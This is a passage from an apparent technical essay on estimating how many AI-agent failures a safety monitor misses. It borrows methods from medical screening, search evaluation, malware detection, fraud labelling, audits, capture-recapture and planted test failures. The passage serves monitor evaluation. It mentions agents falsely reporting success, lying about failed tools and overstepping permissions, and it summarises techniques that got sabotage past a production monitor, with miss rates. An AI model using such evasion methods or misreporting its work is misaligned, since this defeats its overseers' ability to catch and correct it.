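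The model was much less reliable at very low PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers infer that Punglia's team found no cancers among men under 60 with a PSA below 0.9, which put the corrected sensitivity at that threshold at 100%. A single cancer in this group would have reduced it to about 80%. Cronin and Vickers estimate from the later trial that the group had well over 100 cancers.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, had even less information about missed cases. They analysed a study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound and a PSA test. Biopsies were recommended only after a positive result, so of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy. He had it because software had separately found a suspicious area on his scan, and it found no significant cancer. The correction therefore counted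 the other 220 men as having none either, and the sensitivity of MRI barely moved, from 87.5% to 87.9%. If that one biopsy had found significant cancer, the correction would have counted all 221 men as having it, and the sensitivity would have fallen to about 7%.

### Documents that no search system returned

Information retrieval researchers compare search systems on shared test collections, many of them built for TREC, a long-running series of evaluations. A collection contains documents, topics to search for, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Relevant documents are usually so rare that a random sample small enough to judge would probably contain none, according to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an account of a TREC collection on COVID-19. Organisers instead use pooling. They ask people to judge the top-ranked documents from participating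 systems and treat every other document as irrelevant.

A new system then gets no credit for finding a relevant document that no participant ranked highly. Zobel investigated this penalty in 1998. The standard test removes from the pool the relevant documents that only one system contributed, then rescores that system as if it had never taken part. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that Zobel found differences of 0.5% to 3.5%, with some as high as 19% in one early collection.

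The penalty is usually small because different systems return many of the same documents. In the first round of the COVID-19 evaluation, the organisers guaranteed judgments for only the top seven documents per topic from each system that contributed to the pool. Yet for a large majority of submissions, including some that had not contributed, people had judged more than 20 of the top 50 documents on a typical topic.

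Removing one system may not reveal the problem if the remaining systems work similarly. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) argues that a test using only the systems available when a collection was built can reveal a flaw in the collection but can't show that there is none. This became a practical concern with the arrival of systems based on neural networks. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) cites evidence from a 2017 evaluation that neural systems were more likely than traditional ones to find relevant documents that no other system had returned.

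*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) used a stricter test that removed the unique contributions of a whole family of systems at once. Five of the six families were based on neural representations of text, and one on sparse representations, which are closer to traditional word matching. The table shows how many pairs of systems changed order and the largest loss in nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

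| Collection | Pairs that changed order | Largest loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| NQ (general questions) | 0 | 0.008 |

The damage was smallest on NQ, where the families' results overlapped most. Judging the new documents that each added system returned removed all 19 ranking errors. This is partly true by construction, since the full set of judgments defined the correct ranking, but the remedy is sound. The equivalent for a new monitor is reviewing everything it flags instead of only running it on old incidents.

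Selection causes the error in these tests, since only the judged documents change and the systems and topics stay the same. The error is much smaller than in the heart studies because many systems contribute to the pool. A suite built from incidents may have only one contributor. In the running example, version 1 and the rival together catch 87 of 100 failures. On a suite of all 87, version 2 would score between 66% and 75%, depending on how many of its eight extra catches the rival shares. That range is far closer to version 2's true recall of 65% than the 95% it scores on version 1's catches alone.

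The rival's detections contributed cases to the same suite, so it would score 86% even though its true recall is 75%. Pooling can rank systems fairly and still overstate their recall, because documents that every system missed never enter the pool. This matters less to search researchers, who mainly want to know which system is better, than to a monitoring team, which also needs to know how many failures its monitor misses.

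### Malware in the order it appeared

Malware researchers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and published scores for Android malware detectors reach 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that two faults in how researchers choose training and test samples commonly inflate such results. They re-evaluated three published detectors on 129,000 apps that appeared over more than three years.

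The first fault, which they call temporal bias, is to ignore dates. If researchers divide their apps at random, the detector trains on some that appeared after the ones in the test. It can then learn about a kind of malware that the test treats as new. Pendlebury and colleagues require every training app to be older than every test app.

They also require the harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period, since otherwise a detector could score well by telling old apps from new ones. A monitoring team could easily make this mistake by testing on last year's incidents and this week's harmless transcripts. The monitor might then do well just by recognising an older AI model's writing style.

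The second fault, spatial bias, is testing on an unrealistic share of malware. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its F1 score is 0.94 if half of the test apps are malware, 0.90 if one in ten is, and 0.15 if one in a thousand is. The score drops because precision falls from 99% to 8%. A monitoring team can avoid this error by reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, because neither depends on how common failures are.

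Only temporal bias resembles the change in failures that makes an old incident suite misleading. The fall in performance depends on the detector and on how far ahead it is tested, so no single percentage would apply to AI monitors. An extended version of the work, also called *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with repeated retraining. It allows researchers to compare detectors over a stated period, such as the next three months.

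Ordering the test by date doesn't remove selection bias. Malware datasets usually take their labels from antivirus products, so an app that every product missed may count as harmless. Malware researchers can gather enough samples to test a detector month by month, whereas a monitoring team with 50 incidents a year would have about four a month. AI failures can also change abruptly when a developer releases a new model, so it may be better to divide the incidents at the release date than at the end of a month.

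### Fraud that customers report

Banks learn about payment fraud in two main ways. In the first, a model raises alerts and investigators check as many as they have time for. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that these checks cover only a small set of transactions, and that the bank may not learn whether the rest were fraudulent until customers complain. The second is the chargeback, a cardholder's request to reverse a payment. Most fraud labels begin this way, according to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020). The request typically arrives nearly a month after the transaction. Some cardholders never notice the fraud, and some chargebacks have nothing to do with fraud.

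The labels that arrive first therefore depend most on the bank's own model. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that addresses this by combining two classifiers. One is trained on recent alerts that investigators have checked, which helps it keep up with new kinds of fraud. The other is trained on older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive. An adjustable weight controls how much each contributes to the final risk score.

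The size of the remaining error depends on how much of the missed fraud customers report. Suppose the failures in the running example were fraudulent payments, and customers reported 30 of the 40 that version 1 missed, including six of the eight that version 2 would catch and 20 of the 27 that the rival would catch.

| Frauds used in the test | Version 2's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 that version 1 flagged | 95% | 80% |
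| Those 60 and the 30 that customers reported | 70% | 76% |
| All 100 | 65% | 75% |

The customers' reports reverse the ranking and remove most of the error, but the bank has to wait about a month for them. If it compares the models sooner, it will choose the wrong one. The reports would also help less if customers tended to miss the same frauds as the models, such as small payments to familiar shops.

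Unreported fraud can also affect later models. If the bank assumes that every undisputed payment was genuine, its next model will learn from examples of fraud labeled "genuine". The model may then become less likely to flag similar payments, which makes investigators less likely to find them. The same could happen to an AI monitor if its developers trained it on unflagged transcripts and assumed they were all harmless.

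Cardholders are better placed to notice fraud than most users of AI agents are to notice an agent's failures. A card statement lists every payment, and a cardholder who ignores a fraudulent one loses money. An agent's user may never see the commands it ran, and if the agent lies about a failed tool, the user has little reason to complain. But for some failures the user is the best person to ask. A reviewer could ask the person who wrote "clean up old branches" whether they meant the ones on the shared server, just as a bank can ask a customer whether they authorised a payment.

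### Rare failures and imperfect reference tests

A medical study can avoid most verification bias by giving the definitive test to a random sample of patients who test negative. Bigras and de Marval (2005) did this in their cervical screening study, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*. They gave 13,842 women a Pap test, which looks for abnormal cells, and a test for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. They invited the 1,334 women who were positive on either test to have a biopsy, and also biopsied 502 randomly chosen women who were negative on both. None of the 502 had a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer. The corrected sensitivity was 59% for the Pap test and 97% for the HPV test.

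Those 502 women represented 12,508 who had tested negative on both. Finding no lesions among the 502 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, there would be 74 undetected lesions on top of the 104 or so that the study's figures imply, and the HPV test's sensitivity would be 57%. Bigras and de Marval also cite two other studies that found no high-grade lesions in such women. Combining all three gives 1,926 biopsies. If the three populations are alike, the Swiss group would have at most about 20 undetected lesions, and the HPV test's sensitivity would be at least 81%.

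High-grade lesions affected roughly one woman in 130, but in the invented week of agent activity only one transcript in 1,000 contains a failure, and the monitor has already flagged most of those. If reviewers read 500 random unflagged transcripts, they would find no failures about 90% of the time, and the Begg and Greenes formula would give a recall of 100%. If they found one failure, it would give 29%. The true recall is 80%, and a sample of this size could never produce an estimate close to that. The most serious failures are far rarer, with only four break-ins found in Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts.

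Medical researchers also have a better reference test, though it is seldom perfect. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* cites a study of cadavers in which a 12-needle biopsy found only 36% to 53% of all prostate cancers, but at least 80% of the large or clinically significant ones. Such misses bias the measured sensitivity of the PSA test only if they are related to PSA. William Catalona, a urologist on Punglia's team, told Karr that the PSA test also mainly detects larger, more aggressive cancers, so it probably misses many of the cancers that a biopsy misses. Even the trial's sensitivity figure of 20.5% may therefore be too high for all prostate cancers.

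Human reviewers cause the same error when they miss the same failures as the monitor. They must also decide which failures matter. In the prostate trial, a man with cancer had a higher PSA than a man without it 68% of the time. For the most aggressive cancers, the figure was 83%. A monitor might likewise have low recall on unwanted behaviour overall and still catch most of the serious cases.

Using a weaker reference test for negative results causes another problem, which de Groot and colleagues call differential verification. They describe a study of whether doctors could rule out a broken elbow by asking patients to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray. Those who could were supposed to get a phone call about a week later, and an X-ray only if they still had certain problems. But 181 of them had an X-ray anyway, which let de Groot and colleagues estimate what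 the study would have found if every patient had been X-rayed. By that estimate, the share of patients with a normal arm test who had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that doctors wanted.

A monitoring team does something similar if people read the flagged transcripts while a cheaper model checks the unflagged ones. The model may miss failures that a person would have recognised, which would make the monitor's recall look higher than it is. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test. For a monitor, that would mean having people read some of the unflagged transcripts too, and reporting their findings separately from the model's.

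## Estimating what the monitor missed

To estimate recall from a suite score, a team needs evidence about the failures version 1 missed. It can read transcripts the monitor did not flag, compare the monitor with another detection channel, or plant failures and count how many the monitor catches. Each approach depends on an assumption the team can't fully check, and the usual errors make recall look too high.

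Suppose the 100 failures in the running example occurred among 10 million transcripts. Version 1 flagged 10,000 transcripts, including 60 of the failures. The other 40 are among the 9.99 million unflagged transcripts, a rate of about one failure per 250,000 transcripts.

### Random audits and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no failures. If a share p of all unflagged transcripts contain a failure, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, or 0.3% in this example. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical paper on samples like this, Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all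 right?"

For 1,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.3%, which allows about 30,000 missed failures and a recall as low as 0.2%. The audit provides so little information because, with 40 misses among 9.99 million transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 had a 99.6% chance of containing none of them.

To show that there are at most 60 misses, and therefore that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 transcripts without finding a failure. At five minutes each, that is more than 20 years' work for one person. Even if there were only 40 misses, the reviewers would have about a 13% chance of finding none. On average they would find two, which would show only that there are at most about 125 misses and that recall is at least 32%.

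In an audit of that size, each failure found represents 20 misses. Finding none, one, two or three gives an estimated recall of 100%, 75%, 60% or 50%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the estimated recall averages about 65% when the true recall is 60%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) explains that this kind of estimate is biased because recall is a ratio.

Lawyers face the same problem when they search large document collections for evidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones to within two percentage points. For 9.99 million transcripts, two percentage points is about 200,000 transcripts. Even if all 2,399 sampled transcripts were harmless, the upper bound from the rule of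 three would be about 12,500 misses. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for implying that a sample's margin of error also applies to recall.

The rule of three also assumes that the team chose the sample size in advance. A team that checks the limit after every batch and stops when it likes the answer will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. That limit applies to a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that has not appeared before.

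Li and colleagues' method builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which biologists can use to judge what share of animals belong to species they have not yet seen. If five kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 random sessions, the estimated chance that the next session will show a new kind is 5 in 10,000. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave a tighter upper limit on this chance than a simple Good-Turing limit did. It also has versions for tests that draw tasks from a different mix than real use, and for cheap, imperfect labels supplemented by some correct ones. But even a limit of 0.01% per session would allow new kinds of failure in 1,000 of 10 million sessions.

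### Reading more where failures are likelier

Reviewers will find more failures if they concentrate on suspicious transcripts. To do this without distorting the estimate, the team gives every unflagged transcript a score from a second detector, decides how likely each one is to be selected, and weights each failure found by the inverse of that chance:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ

The sum covers the failures that reviewers found, and πᵢ is the chance that the audit would select transcript i. If reviewers read half the transcripts in a group, each failure they found there counts as two.

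Suppose the second detector gives high scores to 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts, including 24 of the 40 missed failures, and reviewers read 5,000 of the high-scoring transcripts and 5,000 of the other unflagged ones.

| Second score | Unflagged transcripts | Missed failures | Transcripts read | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 24 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Low | 9,980,000 | 16 | 5,000 | 1,996 |

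Reviewers will find about 12 failures in the high-score group. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including even one. These 12 failures mean that the monitor caught at most 60 of 72 known failures, or 83%, and the team can study the ones it missed.

The audit still samples very little of the low-score group. More than 99% of the time, reviewers will find no failures there, and the team will estimate 24 misses and a recall of 71%. If they do find one, it will count as 1,996 misses, and the estimated recall will drop to about 3%. These errors average out over many audits, but a team usually runs only one. Even when reviewers find nothing, the rule of three implies that the low-score group could contain up to about 6,000 misses. Lowering that bound to 60 would again require reviewing about 500,000 transcripts, so a weighted audit is much better at detecting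 misses than at ruling them out.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured how much such methods help. One of their six tests used a classifier that was wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 cases. With 500 labels, choosing cases by score reduced the mean squared error of the estimated error rate to about a quarter of its value under random sampling. Dividing the cases into groups as well, and sampling from each in proportion to its size, reduced it to about a sixth. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing by a poorly matched score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding groups made it better. Errors in all these tests were at least a thousand times as common as the misses in the running example.

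Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied this problem for social media companies, which European law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They built a keyword filter for toxic comments that was right about 95% of the time but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To estimate how many toxic comments the filter missed, they used a second classifier to divide the remaining comments into groups and drew a small pilot sample to decide how many to label in each. This required up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling. A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people assign the final labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain for a tool that finds passages about wages. Drawing 60 passages from each of ten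 score groups cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

The weights work only if every transcript has some chance of selection. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access but reviewed only the 2% that its first pass selected, so weighting those findings can't give an estimate of how much unauthorised access the rest contained.

The monitor's own score may be a poor second detector. Sandoval and Topcu found that harmful items a safety classifier had passed often had confident "safe" scores, which contained little useful information. Their probes that read the classifier's internal activity recovered between 29% and 81% of those missed items, depending on the classifier and dataset. Probes that read only the score recovered fewer in every comparison.

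A detector built on a different principle may help more. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. When each detector flagged 10% of cases on one benchmark, a simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of these false successes, while the best language model judge caught 13%. Each caught some that the other missed. The classifier takes about a millisecond per transcript, so it could score 10 million in about three hours. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that the scores of many neural networks are poor estimates of probability, especially for rare categories, so a team should use the scores to choose which transcripts to read, not to count failures directly.

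### Comparing detection channels

Employees' reports cost much less than an audit. Suppose staff report 20 failures and the monitor had already flagged 15 of them. If staff notice failures independently of the monitor, the monitor's share of their reports should match its share of all failures:

15/20 ≈ 60/N, so N ≈ 60 × 20/15 = 80

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which ecologists use to count wildlife. They tag some animals, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. If the monitor catches n₁ failures, the other channel finds n₂, and m appear in both, then the total number of failures N is about n₁n₂/m and the monitor's recall is about m/n₂. Here the estimated recall is 75%, but the true recall is 60%.

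The estimate is too high because both channels are more likely to notice blatant failures. The following breakdown would produce these figures.

| | All failures | Monitor flagged | Staff reported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 56 | 49 | 16 | 14 |
| Subtle | 44 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 | 15 |

Collecting more reports of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the 75% figure. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives a medical example of this problem. Cancer registries combine death certificates with hospital discharge records, and both are more likely to include severe cases.

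If the monitor had flagged all 20 reported failures, the formula would give N = 60, meaning no misses. With 60% recall and independent channels, such a complete overlap would occur about once in 27,000 times. It would therefore be strong evidence that either recall is high or the two channels catch the same failures, but the counts don't distinguish these explanations. If staff learn about failures from the monitor's alerts, the overlap will be complete regardless of recall.

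The recall estimate can also be too low. If the monitor blocks the actions it flags, staff see mostly the failures that got through, so the overlap is small. Poor record-keeping can also lower the estimate. If the team fails to match three of the 15 shared cases, the estimate falls to 12/20, or 60%, which matches the true recall only by coincidence.

One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each kind of failure. In the example, this gives 49 × 16/14 = 56 blatant failures and 11 × 4/1 = 44 subtle ones, for a correct total of 100. But the second estimate depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases it would be 22, and with none the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version of the formula avoids dividing by zero by adding one to each count, but the estimate is still unreliable with so few shared cases.

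Another remedy is to calculate how the estimate changes with different amounts of dependence. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) cites several methods for this. A simple one uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that staff report a failure the monitor flagged, divided by the odds that they report one it missed. The monitor alone caught 45 failures, staff alone caught five, and both caught 15, so the number that neither noticed is the odds ratio times 45 × 5/15.

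| Odds ratio | Failures neither noticed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 1 (independent) | 15 | 75% |
| 2 | 30 | 63% |
| 4 | 60 | 48% |

The true odds ratio in the example is about 2.3, but the team would have to guess it because, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes, the data generally can't verify assumptions about how the channels are related. With a third channel, such as customer complaints, the team could model how pairs of channels are related. They would still need an assumption about all three together, since failures that every channel missed aren't in the data.

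The dependable solution is to make one channel a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) calls this an "anchor stream". In its example, residents volunteer for a disease test during the day. After voluntary testing closes, researchers draw a random sample of the whole population and test it, so that selection can't affect who volunteers. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) shows that the estimate is valid no matter how unrepresentative the other channel is, even if it records only positive results, as a monitor's incident log does.

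For a monitoring team, the anchor stream is a random audit of all transcripts, so it takes as much work as one. A random sample of 500,000 from the 10 million would contain about five failures. Comparing channels that take less work is still worthwhile because each reported failure that the monitor didn't flag is a confirmed miss, even if the formula gives the wrong total.

### Planting failures

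A team that plants failures knows how many there are, so it can measure the monitor's recall on them directly. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 50% to 70%. But planted failures may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, showed how much the method of planting matters. They tested a monitor that OpenAI had formerly used in production, on transcripts in which an agent sabotaged cloud computing settings while doing ordinary work. They kept the tasks the same and changed only how they produced the attacks:

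- They instructed a model to carry out the sabotage, then removed the instructions from the transcript. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks made with two existing prompts.
- They revised the prompts over two rounds, using a different model in the monitor's place for feedback. The miss rate rose to 6.4%.
- They trained the attacking model with rewards for completing the sabotage without alerting a stand-in monitor. The miss rate reached 20.8%.
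- They had another model repeatedly rewrite finished transcripts to get them past stand-in monitors. The miss rate reached 23.0%.

The hardest method for the monitor varied with the type of sabotage. The table gives miss rates for three types, with each rate based on 18 to 45 transcripts.

| Sabotage | Basic prompt | Revised prompt | Reward training | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a login security requirement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
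| Disabling a restriction on file storage | 1% | 9% | 33% | 2% |
| Opening restricted accounts to the internet | 0% | 6% | 33% | 0% |

An evaluator who used only reward training would conclude that the monitor reliably protects the login requirement, but one who used only rewriting would conclude that the monitor is weakest there.

To estimate recall on ordinary failures, the people who write the planted failures should not see the monitor's instructions, verdicts or past catches. Writers who have read the past catches will tend to imitate them, and the planted set will then have the same selection bias as the suite built from past incidents. They may also tune their cases to the monitor if they see its verdicts. They can instead get ideas from security staff, incidents at other companies and a list of what an agent with a given level of access could damage.

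Writing test cases without seeing the monitor can produce false confidence. The two prompts that Griffin and colleagues had before they saw the monitor revealed almost no misses, and their own efforts to find more failed for several weeks. Cases written without seeing the monitor are still suited to estimating recall on mistakes that no one is trying to hide, such as the deleted branches. Cases written to defeat the monitor show how badly it could do if an agent learned to evade it. A team should report the two figures separately, because their average would depend on how many cases of each sort the team happened to write.

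The number of authors matters as well as the number of cases. If the monitor's results on two cases by the same author have a correlation of 0.1, then 200 cases by four authors contain about as much information as 34 independent cases, while 200 cases by 40 authors contain about as much as 143.

### Checking that planted failures are realistic

Planted transcripts often contain clues that real ones lack. Griffin and colleagues found that a model told to complete a "side task" tends to use that phrase in its reasoning, and monitors then quote it as grounds for suspicion. Other clues can make a monitor less suspicious. When an agent appeared to be following an instruction that wasn't in the transcript, the monitor sometimes concluded the agent had imagined the instruction and made an honest mistake.

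Real failures can contain misleading features that no evaluator thought to include in a test, such as Claude Mythos 5's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. Griffin and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its offline monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to this reasoning and about 50% without it. Griffin and colleagues know of no published method of staging attacks that had produced this kind of reasoning.

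One check is to show judges pairs of transcripts, one planted and one from a real incident of a similar kind, and ask which is planted. If they pick correctly in 59 or more of 100 pairs, they are probably seeing a difference, since they would do that well by guessing less than 5% of the time. As a second check, the people who made the planted transcripts use the same method to insert harmless actions into real transcripts, and the team runs the monitor on them. If the monitor flags these much more often than ordinary transcripts, it is reacting to signs of editing as well as to harm.

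Neither check can show that the planted failures cover the right kinds of harm. Griffin and colleagues argue that anyone who uses such tests as evidence about real use should explicitly justify treating the staged attacks as informative, and that nobody yet has a convincing general justification. Making the attacks difficult doesn't settle the matter, because if the monitor does badly, its developers can dismiss the attacks as unrealistic.

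Planted failures are also useful for development, but a team should use separate sets for development and measurement. The natural transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) contained few clear violations, so the researchers created synthetic ones, which they used to help develop their scanners but left out of the final evaluation.

### Testing the whole pipeline

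Griffin and colleagues use a framework from METR with four questions: which agents does the monitor cover, can agents break it, can they hide attacks from it, and can they get attacks past human reviewers even after a flag? Running planted transcripts straight through the monitor tests only whether agents can hide attacks from it. To test the other stages, the team has to plant failures in the traffic before the system selects what to read.

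Suppose a team plants 100 failures. The system samples 80 of them, the monitor flags 48 of those, a filter keeps 36, and reviewers confirm 30. The monitor's recall on the sampled failures is 60%, but the whole pipeline's recall is 30%. The team can also see at which stage it lost each failure, and may find that wider sampling would help more than a better monitor.

Reviewers should not know which cases are planted, or they will read those cases more carefully. There should be few planted cases, because reviewers who come to expect real failures may judge everything more suspiciously. Someone outside the review team needs to keep a list of the planted cases, to prevent an unnecessary emergency response and to remove them from the incident log afterwards.

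### Disputed labels

When failures are this rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort an audit's results. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one harmless transcript in 10,000 a failure. In an audit of 500,000 unflagged transcripts, they will report about 50 false failures along with two real ones. Each find counts as 20 misses, so the team will estimate about 1,040 misses and a recall of about 5%. A second person should therefore review every failure the audit finds, which takes little time because there are few of them.

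Failures that reviewers overlook are harder to notice. If reviewers recognise only three-quarters of the failures they read, the estimated number of misses falls on average from 40 to 30, and recall appears to be about 67%. The team can measure the share that reviewers recognise by planting known failures in the audit queue. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted failures, the team can divide its count of real misses by 0.75, provided that the planted failures are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

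Whoever labels the transcripts should not know whether the monitor flagged them. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested language models as auditors of the work of groups of AI agents. When the work was sound and no agent had raised a concern, the models alleged no defect in any of 7,996 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm about sound work, one model blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases and another did so in 63%. People may be less suggestible, but a team can easily guard against the problem by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts in one queue and hiding the monitor's verdicts.

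Sandoval and Topcu used a language model as a judge, and it agreed fairly well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.84 on the other. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. But harmful items were common in those datasets. If only one transcript in 250,000 contains a failure, even a judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 250 false alarms for every real miss. Such a judge can help choose transcripts for people to read, but it can't replace human review.

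Some disputes will remain after careful review because the rules are unclear or the transcript doesn't show what the user wanted. Reviewers can sometimes settle these by asking the user, as with the deleted branches. It also helps to define failures by what the agent did and what it had permission to do, because a transcript may not show whether the agent intended harm.

If it is still disputed whether some cases are failures, the team should report recall with and without them. Suppose 10 of the monitor's 60 catches and 20 of its 40 misses are disputed. Recall is 60% if all the disputed cases count as failures and 71% if none do. Dropping them without saying so would favour the monitor, because a monitor is more likely to miss borderline cases than clear ones.

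### Combining the evidence

| Method | Main assumption | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit unflagged transcripts | Reviewers recognise failures, and every transcript has a known chance of selection | Reading time, up to hundreds of thousands of transcripts | The sample contains few or no misses, so recall looks too high |
| Compare detection channels | Channels notice failures independently, or the team knows how they are related | Matching reports to flags | Both channels notice blatant cases, so recall looks too high |
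| Plant failures | Planted failures are as hard to catch as real ones | Writing and checking realistic cases | The result depends on who wrote the cases and how |

The methods are more useful together because each can supply information that another lacks. Planted failures measure recall on each kind of failure but not how common each kind is, which the monitor's confirmed catches help to estimate. Suppose the team plants 40 blatant failures and 40 subtle ones, and the monitor catches 35 and 10. Its recall is 87.5% on blatant failures and 25% on subtle ones. It also caught 49 real blatant failures and 11 real subtle ones, so the estimated totals are 49/0.875 = 56 and 11/0.25 = 44. Dividing the 60 real catches by the estimated total of 100 gives the correct recall of 60% without a large audit.

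The estimate is still rough. Catching ten of 40 subtle failures is consistent with a recall of 13% to 41% on such failures, and that uncertainty alone puts overall recall between 42% and 73%. The method also misses any kind of failure that the monitor never catches, because there are no catches to scale up. The weighted audit or staff reports may find some of these failures.

Those two sources also put an upper limit on recall that doesn't depend on how realistic the planted cases are. The audit found 12 missed failures and staff found five. If two failures appear in both sets, the team has 15 confirmed misses, and recall can't be higher than 60 out of 75, or 80%. A planted test that gave 95% would therefore overstate the monitor's recall on real failures.

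The 15 misses also let the team test version 2 on cases that the suite of past catches leaves out. Suppose version 2 flags three of the misses and the rival flags ten. If the team simply added the misses to the suite, version 2 would still lead, with 60 of 75 cases against 58, because the suite would contain four catches for every miss, whereas the estimated ratio is three to two. If the team instead weights catches at 60% and misses at 40%, to match their estimated shares, version 2's recall is 65% and the rival's is about 75%, which reverses the ranking.

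With only 15 known misses to test on, version 2's recall could be anywhere from 59% to 76%, even if the 60% estimate for version 1 is exact. The 15 are also not a random sample of misses, since a second detector or an employee had to find them. If version 2 resembles that second detector, it will do better on them than on the misses nobody has found.

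## Running a test suite over many versions

A recall estimate applies to one version of a monitor. By the next update, the developers have read more incidents, changed the monitor in response and added those incidents to the suite. To keep estimating recall through many updates, a team needs one set of cases that developers may study freely and another that they never see. It also needs a record of where each case came from and who has used it.

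### Two sets of cases

The regression suite contains every past incident, no matter who found it. Developers can read these cases, tune on them and paste them into the monitor's instructions. The team reports retention, which is the share of failures caught by an earlier version that the current version also catches. It separately lists the failures that no earlier version caught as known misses. In the running example, version 2 retains 57 of 60 catches and flags three of the 15 known misses. A combined score of 80% would measure neither retention nor recall.

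The holdout is for estimating recall. It contains failures planted by people who have not seen the monitor, along with some of the failures that staff, customers and auditors find. In its guidance on planned updates to medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly advises that test data be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and generally come from different sites. A monitoring team could take its holdout cases from departments or customers whose incidents the developers have not worked on.

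The team should randomly assign new reports to the two sets before anyone decides which ones are interesting. If developers choose first, they will take the most instructive failures and leave the rest for the holdout. Severe incidents are an exception because developers have to read them immediately. The team should record how many severe cases it removes from the holdout, since the remaining cases will be milder on average than failures overall.

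### A record for every case

A spreadsheet is enough. The entry for the deleted branches might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Family | Deleting shared resources after an ambiguous request |
| Dates | Happened 3 March, confirmed 19 March |
| Channels that found it | Monitor (3 March), customer (17 March) |
| Verdicts | Version 1 flagged it (score 0.71, threshold 0.60); version 2 missed it (0.55) |
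| Readers | One reviewer, two developers |
| Use in tuning | Example in version 3's instructions since 2 April |
| Label | Failure, but one of two reviewers disagreed |

The entry should list every channel that found the failure, not just the first. Many ticketing systems merge a customer's complaint into an existing alert. If the merged ticket no longer shows the complaint, the only failures still credited to customers will be ones the monitor missed, so the monitor's recall on customer-reported failures will appear to be zero.

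Teams often don't keep even basic records of their evaluations. *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake*, advice from the consultancy Innolitics to makers of medical software, warns that engineers at many start-ups can open the test data at any time and that nobody records when or why they evaluate a model. Without that record, a team can't know which of its cases are still suitable for estimating recall.

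### Keeping families together

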